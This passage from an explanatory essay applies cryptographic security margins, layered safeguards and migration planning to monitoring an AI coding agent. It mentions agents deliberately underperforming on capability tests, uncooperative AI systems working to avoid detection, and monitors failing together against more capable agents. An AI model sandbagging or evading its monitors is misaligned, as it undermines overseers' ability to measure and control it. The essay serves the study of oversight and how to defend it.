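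A margin can still protect against some surprises. Suppose the unconfirmed rumour about elliptic curves is true, and a 256-bit curve has only about 85 bits of security. If each step of the new attack takes as much computation as a step of the old one, Lenstra and Verheul's conversion implies that breaking the curve would take around 2 × 10^16 MIPS-years. By their formula, that much computation is infeasible until about 2028. A 205-bit curve, their cautious recommendation for 2026, would have about 68 bits of security, and by the same formula breaking it would have been feasible since 2006. The 256-bit curve would therefore stay usable for another year or two only because of its 51 extra bits, which had looked superfluous.

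### Margins counted in rounds

When a cipher or hash function repeats the same scrambling step, each repetition is called a round. Cryptographers often measure the security margin as the number of rounds in the design minus the largest number that anyone can attack. In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson (2020) argued that these margins are too large and proposed cutting them.

| Design | Rounds specified | Most rounds attacked by 2020 | Rounds proposed | Gain in speed |
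|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES, 128-bit key | 10 | 7 | 9 | 1.1 times |
| ChaCha, a cipher | 20 | 7 | 8 | 2.5 times |
| BLAKE2b, a hash function | 12 | 2.75 | 8 | 1.5 times |
| SHA-3, a hash function | 24 | 5 | 10 | 2.4 times |

The attacks counted here recover a key or break a basic guarantee of the hash function. Attacks that barely improve on trying every key work against more rounds, and so do many that only detect a statistical irregularity.

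In Aumasson's account, designers initially choose high numbers of rounds in large part out of fear. They know that their own failure to break a cipher proves little, and nobody wants to see a cipher eliminated from a competition. Later, the people with the expertise to lower the number have little to gain from faster cryptography, and other people lack the confidence. Attacks also run into diminishing returns. Aumasson's 2020 slides show that the best attack on five rounds of AES took 2^45 steps in 1998 and 2^16 in 2019. Over the same two decades, no comparable attack on the 128-bit version got past seven rounds.

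Aumasson also argues that attacks needing 2^100 steps pose no practical risk, but the paper's main example contains a slip. In it, an attacker has ten billion processor cores that each try ten billion keys a second, and accepts a one-in-a-million chance of success. That requires about 2^80 trials, which Aumasson says would take more than twelve thousand years. The figure should be twelve thousand seconds, or about three and a half hours. No such machine exists, but the paper estimates that Bitcoin miners were computing 2^74 hashes every ten minutes in 2020. At that rate, they would compute 2^80 in about eleven hours.

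One argument for keeping the rounds is that dropping one from AES would save only a tenth of the computing time but give up a third of the margin. Standards are also slow to change, so a margin that turns out to be too small would stay that way for years. In a 2009 passage that the paper quotes, Bruce Schneier argued for adding rounds. He wrote that if people can break *n* rounds, the design should have 2*n* or 3*n*, and that AES-128 should go from 10 rounds to 16.

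AI-assisted attacks in 2026 gave each side some support. Claude Mythos Preview reduced the work needed to attack seven-round AES but did not reach an eighth round, as Aumasson would have predicted. The same model made an attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds practical. LEA remains unbroken because it has eleven more rounds. If its designers had left only one round beyond the best attack, as Aumasson proposed for ChaCha, its users would now be looking for a replacement. Aumasson proposed cuts only for designs that many people have attacked for years, and LEA has had much less attention. His argument is therefore reasonable for AES and ChaCha but risky as a general rule.

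*Too Much Crypto explained*, a later summary that GPT-5.5 drafted and Aumasson heavily edited, puts the point more mildly. Margins are valuable and future attacks are hard to predict, but once a design is comfortably beyond any realistic attack, anyone who wants more margin should have to justify it.

### A margin for the reviewing model

The reviewing model's margin is how much the agent could improve before the model stopped catching enough planted changes. Suppose the company wants the model to catch at least 90 of every 100, and it now catches 95. The model is good enough today, but this result doesn't show how large its margin is.

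Cryptographers find out how close a cipher is to failing by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The company could similarly test weaker monitors by giving the same 100 changes to a series of older, less capable models and noting when the number caught falls below 90. If that happens with a model 12 points lower on a capability scale, the present monitor has a margin of about 12 points. This assumes that only the difference in capability between agent and monitor matters. In the backdoor game that Engels and colleagues studied, opponents gained more from general capability than guards did. Where that happens, the true margin is smaller than the measured one.

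One available scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Individual benchmarks usually stop being informative within one to three years, because the best models approach full marks. The index therefore combines many benchmarks into one score for comparing models from different years. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

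The margin that the company needs can then have four parts, much like the inputs for a key length:

required margin = trend × time to the next test + excess jump + lead of unreleased models + measurement error.

The first term covers ordinary progress. If we assume the company tests every three months, the best agents gain 3.5 points between tests.

The second term covers a release that runs ahead of the trend. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous high of 169, from GPT-6 Astra. Astra had come out about two months earlier, and the trend over those two months accounts for 2.3 of the five points. Only the remaining 2.7 belong in this term, because entering all five would count the trend twice.

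The third term, the lead of unreleased models, depends on who the overseer is. A developer uses its newest model internally before the public index includes it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026 and released the first generally available model of that class on 9 June, so the lead was at least two months. Three months is a plausible assumption for a developer, which adds another 3.5 points. A company that uses only released agents can set this term to zero. Its next agent may well be a model that is still unreleased, but the first two terms already account for the next agent.

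The last factor is measurement error. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. If the agent's and the monitor's scores could each be off by two points, independently, the difference between them could be off by √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points.

| Term | Company using released agents | Developer using its own newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Trend over three months (interval assumed) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
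| Excess jump, as in November 2026 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Lead of unreleased models (assumed) | 0 | 3.5 |
| Measurement error (assumed) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Required margin, in index points | 9.0 | 12.5 |

With a margin of 12 points, the company's monitor would pass and the developer's would narrowly fail. If the company tested only once a year, the first term would be 14 points and the total 19.5, so its monitor would fail too.

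Testing more often shrinks only the first term. Even if the company tested every day, it would need 5.5 points to cover a jump and measurement error. It could avoid most of that by testing each new agent before using it, but it would have to know about every change its supplier makes, including changes to the agent's tools.

One modest jump in a general index is weak evidence for the second term, and a single skill can jump much further. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. These figures already exclude the trend, so they can be used directly in the second term. If a month of progress in hacking is worth as much as a month on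 the general index, seven months is worth 8.2 points and thirteen months is worth 15.2. The company's required margin then rises from 9 points to 14.5, or to 21.5 at the top of the interval.

An agent's skill at exploiting flaws matters most for the sandbox. The reviewing model needs a margin against agents that hide harmful code, and nobody has published a comparable figure for skill at hiding it. The company would have to build its own series of scores from its tests of successive agents.

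### Why a point is less informative than a bit

Each additional bit of security doubles the attacker's work, regardless of the cipher or the year. But on a capability index, a rise from 140 to 150 does not necessarily make an agent harder to oversee by the same amount as a rise from 160 to 170, and no theory connects either rise to how many planted changes a monitor will miss.

The trend is also less settled than the growth of computing power was for Lenstra and Verheul. Epoch AI finds a gain of only 6 points a year for models without reasoning, compared with 14 for the frontier as a whole. A planner who had relied on the slower rate would have been eight points short after one year. The pace of improvement in hacking seems to have changed too. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a UK government assessment that AI systems'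 cyber capabilities now double every four months instead of every eight. If that is right, a seven-month lead now means a 3.4-fold advantage, up from 1.8-fold.

A general index can overstate or understate the skill that matters. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two models at the top of the index, so their high scores overstated how useful they would be. Some early comparisons understated what Mythos Preview could do. Epoch traces part of the confusion to benchmarks on which both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored close to full marks, and part to the existence of two versions of Mythos Preview, the earlier of which really was about level with GPT-5.5. Epoch found no benchmark for finding flaws in source code, as opposed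 to exploiting them, on which the best models still had room to improve.

The company's own test can fail to measure the margin in the same way. This happens if the reviewing model catches all 100 planted changes and so does every older model the company tries. The company needs changes that are hard enough for some monitor to miss, just as cryptographers need versions of a cipher with few enough rounds to break.

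Much of the confidence in a cipher's security margin comes from how many outsiders have tried to reduce it. The AES design is public, and outsiders have been attacking it since 1998. A company's monitor is usually private, and it faces a new agent every few months. Outsiders may also be unable to measure the agent properly. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safeguards made Fable 5 refuse some test questions or pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened on about 8% of the tasks when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its index, so the score partly reflects Opus's answers. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release publicly, had no independent evaluation.

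Unlike a cipher, an agent may also deliberately do worse in a test than it can. If an agent scores 160 but could have scored 170, the true margin is ten points smaller than the company believes. Repeating the test will not help, because the agent may hold back every time. The 2.8 points for measurement error cover only random error. The company has no defensible number for deliberate underperformance, so it needs other evidence that the agent is trying.

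A security margin is also much easier to add to a cipher. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key takes AES from 10 rounds to 14, which requires about 40% more computing and makes an exhaustive search 2^128 times longer. A monitor has no such setting, so to gain ten points, the company has to find a monitor ten points better or keep an agent ten points weaker. If the agent is already one of the best models available, a much better monitor may not be available, and the company would have to put off the upgrade.

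Like the formula for key lengths, this one does not account for sudden collapses. A monitor that depends on the agent's reasoning text can lose its advantage in a single release. GPT-6 Astra, for example, showed a sudden increase in control over its reasoning text, which a general index could not have revealed. The company would have to measure that control directly, and a larger margin in index points would not make up for the lost advantage.

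### EleutherAI's model of the oversight race

The margin formula holds the monitor fixed while agents improve. In practice, developers also use AI systems to build better monitors, so oversight might keep pace. In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a mathematical model of whether it does.

The model divides the AI work that goes into building the next AI systems into two kinds, cooperative and uncooperative. Work is uncooperative if a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag it and if it tends to make successor systems behave the same way. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Developers intercept part of this leakage and part of what uncooperative work passes on, but only where they have already found and fixed the problem.

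A simplified version, without human labour or the work that filters throw away, is

next share = (1 − *f*) × (*k*(1 − *u*) + *u*),

where *u* is the present uncooperative share, *k* is the rate of leakage and *f* is the fraction that developers intercept. Cooperative and uncooperative systems reproduce equally well here, as in EleutherAI's central case. Take a share of 5%, as EleutherAI does, and an invented leakage rate of 6%. If developers intercept a quarter, the next share is 0.75 × (0.057 + 0.05), or 8%, and repeating the calculation takes it to about 15%, where it settles. If they intercept 40%, it settles at about 8%.

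In the full model *f* is not constant. The fraction of problems that developers detect is

*m* / (*m* + *e*),

where *m* stands for the kinds of failure that monitoring covers and *e* for the kinds it does not. People and cooperative AI systems add to *m*. The other quantity, *e*, grows because larger and more automated systems are harder to follow, and also because uncooperative systems work on avoiding detection. A rise in the uncooperative share therefore makes detection worse, which raises the share further. A fall has the opposite effect. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so a faster pace of development gives the same path in fewer months.

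On EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share rises from 5% to about 25%. It passes 10%, the somewhat arbitrary threshold EleutherAI sets for high risk, roughly 1.4 years after AI systems contribute as much to AI development as people do. Either devoting about three times as much effort to monitoring or fixing known problems about six times faster would keep the share below 10%. Faster fixing alone cannot bring it below about 8%, because developers cannot fix problems they have not found.

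EleutherAI reaches the 25% by treating all of today's observed misbehaviour as if it passed itself on to later systems, so the figure is not a forecast. EleutherAI concedes that not all misbehaviour does this now, but expects it to become more common. If only a tenth did so, the share would end at about 1.5%. The model also holds the rates of leakage and repair constant and assumes that developers do not change course when they see trouble. Several of the most important inputs have only weak evidence behind them, and modest changes to those inputs turn success into failure. The model is therefore better for finding out which quantities matter than for predicting their values.

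EleutherAI ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, and 35% of the runs ended well. Among runs where developers would have observed no more misbehaviour than today at the point where AI systems and people contribute equally, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of runs where they would have observed more. The same comparison made later, when AI labour is five times human labour, separates the runs better, at 79% and 22%. But EleutherAI concludes that "a clean record never certifies safety", because every run that ended well had a counterpart that ended badly, with observed misbehaviour that stayed within two percentage points of the good run's level indefinitely.

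Developers can make the record more informative by keeping old models and logs and re-examining them with newer tools. The newer tools should find misbehaviour that the older ones missed, a pattern EleutherAI found in the documents Anthropic publishes with its models. If successive tools eventually stop finding more misbehaviour in the same old model, the total found is probably close to the true figure, and comparing it with the original audit's count gives an estimate of how much that audit missed.

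The company could do this with its own logs. Suppose the reviewing model flagged 20 harmful changes in last year's work, and a better monitor, reading the same log, finds those 20 and ten more. The reviewing model then caught at most two thirds of the harmful changes. This comparison directly measures an error that the margin formula had to assume. An engineer would have to confirm that the ten new cases are real, because a monitor that merely raises more false alarms would produce the same numbers.

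## Combining safeguards that may fail together

A company that cannot get a wide enough margin on any one safeguard can use several, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Engineers call this *defence in depth*. Its value depends on whether the safeguards fail for separate reasons.

### What three layers are worth

If *n* layers of safeguards fail independently, each with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is *p*^*n*. Three layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail one time in a thousand. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten such layers, which would all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together.

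Most real arrangements lie between these extremes. Reliability engineers often approximate them with the *beta-factor model*, which assumes that a share *b* of each layer's failures comes from a cause that disables every layer at once. The chance that all layers fail is then about

*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.1, *n* = 3 and *b* = 0.2, the shared cause contributes 0.02 and the separate failures contribute 0.08^3, or about 0.0005. The total chance that all three layers fail is about 0.02, roughly 20 times the 0.001 for independent layers. Adding layers barely helps because it reduces only the contribution from separate failures. With ten layers the chance is still about 0.02, whereas halving *b* with three layers lowers it to 0.011.

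Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call this the de facto model because an international safety standard, IEC 61508, includes it. The model is crude because, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, it assumes that the shared cause disables every component, though a real one might disable two of three. Engineers can estimate *b* for pumps and valves from years of failure records. Nobody has such records for AI safeguards, so the 0.2 here is only an illustration.

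### A more capable agent as a shared cause

Safeguards in a power station might fail together because of a shared cause such as a flood or a maintenance error. In AI oversight, the shared cause can be the ability of the system being overseen. The same improvements in training may make a new agent better at mathematics, at finding software flaws and at anticipating its monitor. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found both the attack on HAWK and thousands of software vulnerabilities.

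Suppose one new agent in ten is unusually capable, and each of three layers fails with probability 0.5 against such an agent and 0.01 against an ordinary one. Averaged over all agents, each layer fails 5.9% of the time. If the layers failed independently at that rate, all three would fail together about once in 4,900 cases. But all three fail against an unusually capable agent with probability 0.5^3, or 12.5%, so the true rate over all agents is about one in 80. In the beta-factor formula, this corresponds to a *b* of about 0.21. The layers in this example fail together only because they all face the same agent, not because they share a flaw.

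Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions that could defeat them. They judged that four of the techniques, including debate and training on human feedback, could fail if capabilities became extreme or jumped suddenly, and that a fifth was unclear. Three techniques that fit easily into today's training methods had almost all their weaknesses in common. Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is exploratory, and most of the techniques shape a model during training instead of overseeing it afterwards.

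### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

A second monitor is one of the easiest layers to add. The company could have a model from another developer read the same code, in the hope that the two models would have different blind spots.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, called CAPA:

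CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that both models choose the same option, averaged over multiple-choice questions. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If both models are right 90% of the time on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1²/3, or 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A CAPA of zero means that the models agree no more often than independent models would.

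Nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models to questions drawn from a set of 8,707, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this reflects accuracy, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained when Goel and colleagues controlled for that. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

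The same researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The study does not establish why, and its similarity measure covers only multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in different data. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third for random guesses.

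More recent work has measured how much a panel of judges is worth. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, both use the formula

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between the judges' errors.

| Panel | Judges | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two styles of prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 3.5 |
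| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models and five small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 3.8 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 2.2 |

The three models in the second row were each right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, fewer than one would be expected. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, and its best single member scored 71.8%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

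Some pairs of models are less alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between a Claude model and a Gemini model over 62 questions, though several other models remained highly correlated. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of judge. The company cannot infer from two models' developers or designs that their errors are independent, so it has to measure how often the models it uses fail together.

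None of these studies tested monitors that were looking for sabotage in code. If their figures did carry over, the company could estimate the chance that two monitors both miss a harmful change:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The reviewing model misses 5% of planted changes. If a second frontier model also missed 5% and its errors were independent, both would miss only 0.25%. With the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, both would miss 2.9%. The average correlation between frontier and small open models was only 0.07. At that correlation, a small model that misses 20% of the changes would be a better addition than the second frontier model, because it and the reviewing model would both miss only 1.6%.

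This works only if an alarm from either monitor is enough to hold back a change. In a majority vote, weak judges can outvote a good one. The eleven-member panel in the table scored 91.5% by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

A low average correlation between votes can also hide a shared blind spot. Hossain and colleagues simulated one by relabelling up to a fifth of their items so that a group of biased judges, and nearly always the majority of the panel, got them wrong. The correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent while its decisions became less reliable. The company should therefore check which harmful changes both monitors miss, as well as how often they agree overall.

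### Two locks on one key exchange

Cryptographers have a way to combine two schemes when they do not fully trust either. A *hybrid key exchange* runs two key agreements based on different mathematical problems and derives the final key from both results. In simplified form,

key = H(*s*₁, *s*₂),

where *s*₁ might come from an elliptic curve and *s*₂ from the lattice scheme ML-KEM. An attacker who learns only one of the two secrets still cannot compute the key.

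*Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3* (Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron, 2026) describes how to do this in TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. Each side joins the two schemes' messages end to end and sends them as one, so the hybrid needs no extra round trip. Stebila and colleagues write that ideally nobody would use a hybrid, because everyone would have confidence in a single algorithm. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026) defines three combinations of ML-KEM with elliptic curves.

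The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has spent much of the past year arguing about whether to publish a specification for using ML-KEM without the elliptic curve. In *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein argues against using ML-KEM alone. He first points out that ML-KEM's reference software has needed three rounds of emergency patches for timing attacks, and that most ML-KEM libraries have issued patches too.

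Bernstein's second argument is that estimates of lattice security keep falling. A 2010 paper estimated that breaking a lattice scheme of dimension 256 would take about 2^150 operations. Many small improvements in attacks have since brought that number far down, and two more speedups appeared in late 2025. ML-KEM uses lattices with several algebraic components partly because attacks had advanced against those with only one, and Bernstein asked in June whether the attacks would extend to several. Anthropic's quantum algorithm of November did so in theory, but it would need impossibly large resources. Bernstein compares the elliptic curve to a seatbelt because it adds almost no overhead and limits the damage if something else goes wrong.

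The extra elliptic-curve layer adds little overhead, which supports the case for keeping it. It takes 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing, according to Lee (2026) in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, a message urging people to oppose the specification. The public key of the middle version of ML-KEM is already 1,184 bytes long, so the curve adds less than 3%.

Supporters of publication mostly make a different point. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, replies that the document gives a stable description for people who have already chosen ML-KEM alone. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, adds that some procurement rules require a standalone scheme, that other standards bodies want something to cite, and that implementations already exist. Using one scheme also makes the exchange smaller, with fewer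 parts. On security, Bernstein was answering a participant who had called the risk to ML-KEM not severe because no known attack used its structure to beat general lattice attacks. Bernstein cites a February 2026 paper that claims such an attack, with an advantage of a few bits.

The first consultation ended in late 2025 without consensus. In July 2026, after a third, the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and experts but would not explain how they had counted. The specification, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), was awaiting publication in October. Its marking means the IETF has made no statement about its suitability, whereas the most common hybrid is marked "recommended". Tanja Lange, another opponent, expects readers to take publication as an endorsement anyway.

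Publishing a description of ML-KEM alone is defensible, but that does not make ML-KEM alone a good choice where a hybrid is available. The December disclosures may have weakened the older half of the hybrid. If the rumour about 256-bit elliptic curves is true, the most common hybrid relies mainly on ML-KEM against an attacker with $100 million to spend. It would still be at least as strong as ML-KEM alone, provided that the software is sound. The company could protect its model weights with the hybrid that pairs ML-KEM with P-384, which would have a larger security margin if the rumour is true.

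### Choosing layers whose assumptions differ in kind

The best partner for a safeguard is one that would still work if a discovery, or an improvement in the agent, defeated the first. Combining a lattice scheme with an elliptic-curve scheme is therefore better than combining two lattice schemes, but both would fail if secure public-key cryptography turned out to be impossible. If the company also mixed in a secret that an employee had installed by hand on both machines, an eavesdropper would have to steal that secret too, since they could not work it out mathematically.

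Dung and Mai apply similar reasoning to their seven techniques. They single out debate and representation engineering, which reads and adjusts a model's internal activations. Representation engineering avoids most of debate's weaknesses, such as the risk that two debaters collude against the judge. Debate can expose a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, which representation engineering may miss. Of the seven conditions, only training that carries over to new situations in dangerous ways could cause both to fail. Whether developers can combine the two in practice is an open question.

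The coding agent's four safeguards already rest on different kinds of assumptions, but they do not all protect against the same harm. The log records the agent's actions but does not stop them, and the sandbox does not check the code that leaves it. Only the reviewing model and the engineer's approval can stop a harmful change from reaching customers. The approval code is almost impossible to guess, but an engineer who approves whatever the model passes will enter a valid one for a harmful release. The chance that a harmful change gets through is then still 5%, because the engineer repeats the model's mistakes. The engineer could avoid this by inspecting some changes before seeing the model's verdict.

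Other shared causes connect the safeguards too:

| Shared cause | What it could defeat together | How the company could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| One kernel flaw | The sandbox, the log's signing key and the release server | Put the signing key and the release server on separate machines with different operating systems |
| Similar training | The reviewing model and a second monitor | Choose a second monitor by its measured errors, and add fixed rules, such as a ban on changes to billing code |
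| One break in key agreement | The approval code's secrecy and the encryption of weights in transit | Install a key by hand for the approval code |
| One tired engineer | The response to alerts and the approval of releases | Give the two jobs to different people |

A much more capable agent could still defeat several of these layers at once. The chance that every layer fails is no higher than the chance that the most reliable one fails, so it helps to include at least one layer whose reliability does not depend on the agent's ability. A ban on changes to billing code comes close, because it does not require anyone to recognise harmful code. However, software must enforce the ban, and a flaw in that software could let a prohibited change through.

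### When another layer makes things worse

Layers that differ in kind cost more than copies of the same layer, because the company needs people who understand each of them. They can also produce more false alerts. The reviewing model already gives the engineers about 100 a month. If the small second monitor wrongly flags 5% of the same 10,000 changes, it adds nearly 500 more, and the engineers may start to dismiss alerts that they would once have read. The fixed rules also add work, because a person now has to make every change to the billing code.

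Each layer also adds software that must be trusted. A monitor that reads the agent's files needs a connection to the sandbox, and if it holds passwords or can approve actions, a flaw in it may give the agent more access than it had before. Adding a layer creates a new risk even in a hybrid key exchange, which combines ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. Connolly points out that ML-KEM reveals some output of the sender's random-number generator to the other party. If the generator is weak, that party may be able to work out the generator's internal state and predict the sender's other secrets. The curve alone does not have this risk, and the remedy is a good generator.

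In the three-layer example, with *p* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, adding a fourth layer lowers the chance of total failure from 0.0205 to 0.0200, a reduction of about one in 2,000, so even a small new risk can cancel the benefit. If the new layer's software has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving the agent a way around all four layers, adding it leaves the company worse off. Halving *b* for the three existing layers would reduce the chance of total failure by about 20 times as much as adding the fourth layer.

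## Deciding when to retest, replace or stop relying on a safeguard

Replacing a safeguard takes time, so a company has to start before the old one fails. Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo, proposed a simple test of whether there is still time. Let *x* be how long the protection must last, *y* how long the replacement takes, and *z* how long until the assumption behind the old safeguard breaks. If

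*x* + *y* > *z*,

it is already too late to start. Data encrypted on the last day before the switch has to stay secret until *x* + *y* from now, and attackers will be able to read it before then.

### Mosca's inequality for model weights and for a monitor

Suppose the company sends its agent's weights to a rented data centre over a connection that relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve. The weights must stay secret for ten years, and switching to a post-quantum scheme takes six months. If the rumour about elliptic curves is true, attackers might be able to break the curve about two years from now. Then *x* + *y* is 10.5 years and *z* is 2, so the company should have started switching 8.5 years ago, in the middle of 2018. It should still switch as fast as it can, because each transfer before then gives attackers more data to record, which they could decrypt later.

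Each signed approval matters for only five minutes, so *x* is almost zero and the company has a year and a half to spare.

Nobody outside a small group knows *z*, but the company can work out what it is assuming about *z*. If it keeps sending weights this way for six more months, it is relying on the curve remaining unbroken until the middle of 2037. Few cryptographers would rely on that today, whatever they think of the rumour.

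For the reviewing model, *x* is how long the company relies on one test result before it tests again, because a monitor's verdict is not a secret that has to be kept. Suppose the company tests every three months and needs four months to find, try out and install a better monitor. The current monitor has a margin of 12 points on the capability index, of which the company reserves 5.5 for a sudden jump and for measurement error. At 14 points a year, agents use up the other 6.5 points in about 5.6 months. The next test, in month three, shows that the margin is shrinking, but the new monitor isn't in place until month seven, about six weeks too late. Testing every month instead would bring *x* + *y* down to five months. The company could also keep a better monitor on trial at all times, so that installing it takes one month instead of four.

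Unlike cryptographers, the company has some control over *z*. Attackers' methods improve whether or not anybody is ready, but the reviewing model faces a stronger agent only when the company or its supplier installs one.

### Twenty-five years of retiring SHA-1

SHA-1 is a hash function with a 160-bit output, which NIST published in 1995. Finding a collision in any 160-bit hash takes at most about 2^80 steps, and for ten years nobody knew a faster way for SHA-1. In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack that needed 2^69 steps, about 2,000 times fewer. The attack was still impractical to run, but it showed that the design was weaker than its users had assumed.

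A successor, SHA-2, had been available since 2001. In 2006 NIST told US federal agencies to stop making SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010, a deadline it later moved to the end of 2013. The companies that issue website certificates did not stop using SHA-1 for new ones until the start of 2016, and the Chrome browser began to reject the old ones only in late January 2017. On 23 February 2017, after twelve years of warning and about four weeks after Chrome's change, researchers at Google and CWI Amsterdam published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. This took about 2^63 hash computations, the equivalent of 6,500 years on one processor and 110 years on one graphics processor.

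Other users were not ready. Soon after the announcement, somebody added the two files to the code repository of the browser engine WebKit, which stopped working because its software assumed that different files have different hashes. By 2020 researchers had a stronger kind of collision, which they estimated would cost about $45,000. In December 2022 NIST set the end of 2030, 25 years after the first attack, as the final date for US agencies to stop using SHA-1 altogether.

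NIST withdrew SHA-1 one use at a time. It disallowed new signatures first, because a forger can exploit a collision when a signature is made. It still allowed people to check old signatures, as "legacy use", and to use keyed hashes built on SHA-1, whose security does not depend on collisions being hard to find. The company could retire its reviewing model in the same way. A monitor that can no longer judge the newest agent may still be good enough to judge an older one or to sort last year's logs.

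### Building systems that can change algorithms

Much of the delay in replacing SHA-1 came from products that could not use any other algorithm. *Cryptographic agility* means building systems so that people can swap the algorithm without redesigning the rest. A security chip with one fixed signing algorithm lacks this agility. In an agile system, each signature or message carries a label that names its algorithm, and the software uses the label to look up the right procedure. The owner also keeps an inventory of where each algorithm is used and rehearses the switch.

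Agility also creates a risk, because a system that accepts several algorithms is only as safe as the weakest. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the short "export" keys that the US government had required in the 1990s, and that an attacker could force connections to use them. The servers' owners had assumed that an option nobody chose was harmless. Retiring an algorithm therefore requires both adding the new one and removing the old one, and the danger lasts until the old one is removed.

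The company can also make its monitor easy to replace. If every monitor uses the same format for proposed changes and the same format for verdicts, engineers can run a candidate alongside the current monitor for a month and compare the two. If they switch, they would also have to remove the old monitor's power to approve changes, or the weaker monitor could still approve the agent's work.

The move to post-quantum cryptography shows how fast a timetable can change. The United States and Britain had planned to finish by 2035, but ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that they now aim to finish by the start of 2031. When the US government called for a faster move on 2 December, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed it the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Three days later,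 in the statement confirming the newly found weaknesses, Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own migration, which had been several years away.

| Who | What should be finished | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems, with critical ones earlier | First half of 2027 |
| Cloudflare | Its entire platform, including authentication | 2029 |
| US and British authorities | The general move to quantum-resistant encryption | Start of 2031 |

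Cloudflare set its date in April, before the weaknesses became public. It did so because of advances in quantum computing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare fast-tracks post-quantum rollout as new research puts encryption on notice* (2026). The two AI developers know what their models found, and they have given themselves about seven months. An organisation that plans on 2031 without knowing the details might take that deadline as a hint about *z*, although the developers also have unusually valuable secrets to protect.

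### A register for the coding agent

Cryptographers can retire an algorithm in an orderly way because somebody has written down where it is in use and what would count as a reason to stop. AI oversight often lacks such a record. UK AISI warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because many of the properties it relies on are not routinely tracked. The remedy is a register with one row per safeguard. For the company it might look like this on 5 December 2026, with invented test dates and results:

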